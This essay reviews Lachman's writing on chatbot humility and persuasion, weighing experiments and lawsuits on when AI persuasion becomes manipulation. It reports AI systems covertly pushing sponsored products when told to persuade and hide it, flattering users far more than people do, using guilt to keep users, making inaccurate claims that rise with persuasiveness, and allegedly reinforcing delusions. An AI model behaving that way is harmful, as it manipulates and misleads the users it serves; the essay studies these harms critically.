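Lachman ended his essay by suggesting that AI could have a little humility. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested something like this in *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but their own answers became more accurate. Further analysis suggested that this was because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

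Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects than "I'm not sure", and those effects weren't statistically significant. This is awkward for Lachman, who objects to programs that talk as if there were a person behind them. "I'm not sure" works in a conversation because people know what it means when a friend says it, so the more effective warning may depend on the same illusion he wants designers to reduce.

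Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the model's explanations to match its internal confidence, so that they sounded unsure only when that confidence was low. People's confidence in the answers then moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lachman's pencil sketch is therefore more practical than it first appears, because the model's internal confidence can help show which answers are rough.

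A model's confidence can't reveal every error, because a model may be as confident in a false fact it has learned as in a true one. It would then present the error with no sign of doubt. Developers would also have to take the measure of confidence from the model's probabilities or from training designed for the purpose. Asking the model how sure it is may not be enough, as Claude's false claim to have carried the 1 when adding suggests.

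## When does a chatbot's persuasion become manipulation?

Lachman's second chatbot essay is about chatbots that try to change what people think or buy. People usually call it manipulation when influence bypasses someone's judgement, though they disagree about where persuasion ends. Lachman doesn't define manipulation, but he writes that the same techniques can "empower or exploit", depending on who is in control, what they want, and whether users have given "meaningful consent". These conditions settle some cases easily, but they leave out whether the chatbot's claims are true, which experiments suggest is a large part of the problem.

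### The argument of the 2026 essay

The Conversation published the essay no later than 13 May 2026, when Stuff reprinted it and credited The Conversation. Lachman begins with a billboard and a used-car salesman. People can walk away from both because everyone knows they want to sell something. A chatbot's pitch may be invisible to the user and sound like a trusted friend, and no outsider sees it. The pitch can also draw on hundreds of earlier conversations about the user's health, money and relationships.

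Lachman gives two invented examples. In one, a nurse has told an employer's AI platform about poor sleep, burnout and the cost of a divorce. The hospital is short-staffed and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate. The nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them, and Lachman asks, "Who is it working for in that moment?" In the other, a chatbot tells its user that they have been sleeping only 5.4 hours a night, blames relationship stress, recommends a new sleep medication and offers to book an appointment for 2 p.m. tomorrow.

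The nurse's case is more convincing because the hospital gains if the nurse accepts a bad rate. Lachman doesn't say who profits from the sleep medication, and the advice might be good. He admits the advice could feel like help from a thoughtful friend, or as if a stranger had read your diary.

Lachman also writes that chatbots could gradually shift how people see the world, and could look for moments when someone is lonely or angry. He cites research finding that AI models affirm what their users do 50% more than other people would, and that some chatbots use guilt or the fear of missing out to keep users from leaving. But he accepts that persuasion is often welcome, as with reminders to take medicine or give blood. He calls for systems that are transparent, respect users' dignity and strengthen their independent judgement.

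Lachman overstates one step of his argument when he writes that personalised messages leave "no trace" and are impossible to police. A chatbot can only mine hundreds of old conversations if somebody has stored them. The company may therefore have a record that the public can't see, and a court or regulator could demand access to it.

### Two chatbots and three conditions

Lachman doesn't present his conditions as a checklist, but they can serve as one:

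- **Control:** who decides how the chatbot behaves?
- **Goals:** do they want what the user wants?
- **Consent:** does the user know about the persuasion and agree to it?

Suppose a smoker who wants to quit signs up for a chatbot run by a public health service. The chatbot mentions his children, adds up what he spends and messages him at the hour when he usually buys cigarettes. This pressure is personal, emotional and persistent, but it clearly isn't manipulation, because the service has nothing to sell, the goal is the smoker's own and he asked for the pressure. Lachman is right that the techniques alone don't determine whether persuasion is manipulative.

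Suppose the smoker only asked about a cough. Stopping would still be good for him, but he may not want to stop. Lachman's examples of welcome persuasion "reinforce values we already hold", which suggests that the chatbot shouldn't urge him to quit. Most people would expect a doctor to bring up his smoking anyway. We can't apply the test to this case without knowing whether "goals" means what users want or what is good for them.

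A shopping assistant that takes money from a shoe brand is easier to judge, at least at first. A runner asks for the best pair under $100, and the assistant steers her to the brand without mentioning the payment. The assistant fails because the operator's goal conflicts with the runner's and she hasn't agreed to it.

The operator might reply that she ticked a box at sign-up and that the terms mention paid promotion. Lachman's word "meaningful" presumably rules this out, but he doesn't explain what would be enough. A reasonable minimum is that she knows about the payment when she gets the recommendation and can refuse paid advice without losing the assistant. The nurse might not get even that, since it's hard to refuse a platform an employer has chosen.

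### Would a label be enough?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built something close to this shopping assistant. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers use either a search page or a chatbot to choose a Kindle book, which they would receive after the study. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. To calculate the detection score, they took the share of the products each participant named as promoted that really were promoted, then averaged it across participants. Anyone who noticed nothing counted as zero.

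| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade made the difference, while replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect by itself. The label and warning were much clearer than a box at sign-up, but they reduced the effect of persuasion by only 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, also concluded from their own study that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

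People who saw the labels knew about the promotion and may simply have liked the book, so the chatbot didn't necessarily manipulate all of them. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people who had faced persuasion kept theirs about as often as the others. About 5 percentage points fewer kept their books after learning which ones were sponsored. The stakes were also low because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were on average no worse than the rest, whereas a company that pays for promotion may be selling something worse.

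Warnings can work better than this. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. But the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so distrust made people less receptive to good arguments. A warning that makes people more sceptical of the shopping assistant could also make them more sceptical of the stop-smoking chatbot.

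### Does personal information make the difference?

Lachman mainly fears that a chatbot will use what it knows about someone to persuade them. He writes that, in studies, tailored messages were "65 per cent more persuasive" than messages from a person or from an AI with no personal data. The figure probably comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), and if so, he misread it.

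They had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. With a personalised GPT-4 as the opponent, the odds of ending in closer agreement with the other side were 81.2% higher than with an ordinary human opponent. If two equal debaters have odds of 1 to 1, this makes them 1.812 to 1, or

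$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 64.4\%.$$

Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time. This figure measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, not how much more persuasive it was.

When Lachman wrote, the paper reported that personalised AI had a significant advantage over AI without personal data. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published *Author Correction*, which reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still 48.7% higher odds, but the plausible range runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the experiment can't show that the personal data helped.

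A far larger study found that personalising a model's arguments makes them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving a model information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added more, raising the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60.

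This counts against Lachman's emphasis on personal data, but it doesn't refute the nurse example. The models in these experiments had demographic facts and people's explanations of their political views, but no information about their debts or sleeping problems. Knowing about an overdue bill would do little to help a model change someone's mind about immigration policy. It would be much more useful for persuading them to take an extra shift, but neither experiment involved that kind of decision.

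Lachman also writes that such content is four times as effective as advertising at changing political opinions. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* supports the direction of this claim, describing experiments in which conversations with an AI advocate shifted candidate preferences more than video advertising typically does. But it cautions against applying any of these effect sizes to health, the subject of Lachman's sleep-medication example.

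### More claims, and more false ones

The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were most persuasive, but also less accurate, when they made many checkable claims. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which between six and seven (29.7%) would be inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which about one (16.0%) was inaccurate.

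The false claims may be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. A developer could therefore try to keep the persuasion and remove the errors.

Users probably can't filter out the errors themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared and could win cash prizes. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). This fits the earlier evidence that people trust chatbots too much, and here the chatbot was arguing for a position.

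These results show that the three conditions are not enough. Suppose the health service tunes its stop-smoking chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, and the chatbot starts inventing statistics about lung disease. The conditions are still met, because the service is in control, wants the smoker to stop and has his consent. But he is reasoning from false information, so the chatbot has got around his judgement without his noticing. Lachman's closing demand that technology should "support reflective choice" would rule this out, so the test needs it as a fourth condition, covering how the chatbot persuades.

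Speed matters too. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI's responses to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Lachman asked for humbler interfaces in 2023, and a slower, briefer one might give people more time to think.

### When persuasion does good

The ability to produce relevant facts quickly can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They gave GPT-4 Turbo these answers and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person against the theory. After three rounds of conversation, lasting 8.4 minutes on average, belief had fallen by about 20%, and the effect was still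 there two months later. Belief changed little in a control group that talked to the AI about something else.

The paper has needed correcting. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers told the journal *Science* that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. Their corrected data (Costello, Pennycook and Rand 2024, *Data from*, updated September 2026) include 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract, but the reduction in belief is still about 20%. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also found that dialogues with an AI reduced these beliefs, even when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a reduction for theories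 about health.

This is personalised persuasion by a system whose controllers wanted to change people's minds. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI, but not that it had instructions to persuade them. That is a problem on a strict reading of Lachman's consent condition. Yet many people would hesitate to call it manipulation, because the AI answered participants' evidence with better evidence and left them to judge it. Persuading people this way may partly make up for their incomplete consent.

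The same kind of conversation can do harm, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows. And persuading people to support a good cause doesn't require a special technique. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7. Whether the extra 14 pence is welcome depends on what the AI told donors about the charity.

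### Opinions over months

Lachman's claim that chatbots could gradually reshape someone's worldview is harder to test, since most experiments involve one conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of a single chat therefore mostly fades, but people who use a chatbot every day have much less time between conversations for that to happen.

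AI can also influence people without making an argument. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions, and few people realised it. This is closer to Lachman's worry than a debate is, because someone writing an essay has no particular reason to be on guard.

### The states' case against OpenAI

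On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Among other harms, they say, ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm or violence. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

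The states still have to prove these allegations. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that they rest on consumer protection law. This brings them close to Lachman's consent condition, because people can't meaningfully agree to a risk that a company has hidden from them.

His condition about goals fits less well. The hospital in his example wants the nurse to take the shift, and the shoe brand wants the runner to buy its shoes, but OpenAI has no obvious interest in a user's delusions. If the states are right, the harm came from a design meant to make ChatGPT pleasant to use. A company can be responsible for foreseeable effects it never wanted, so a test based only on hidden agendas would miss cases like this.

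OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. In the statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, but conceded that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. Most of these measures are for young users, but the states also accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults.
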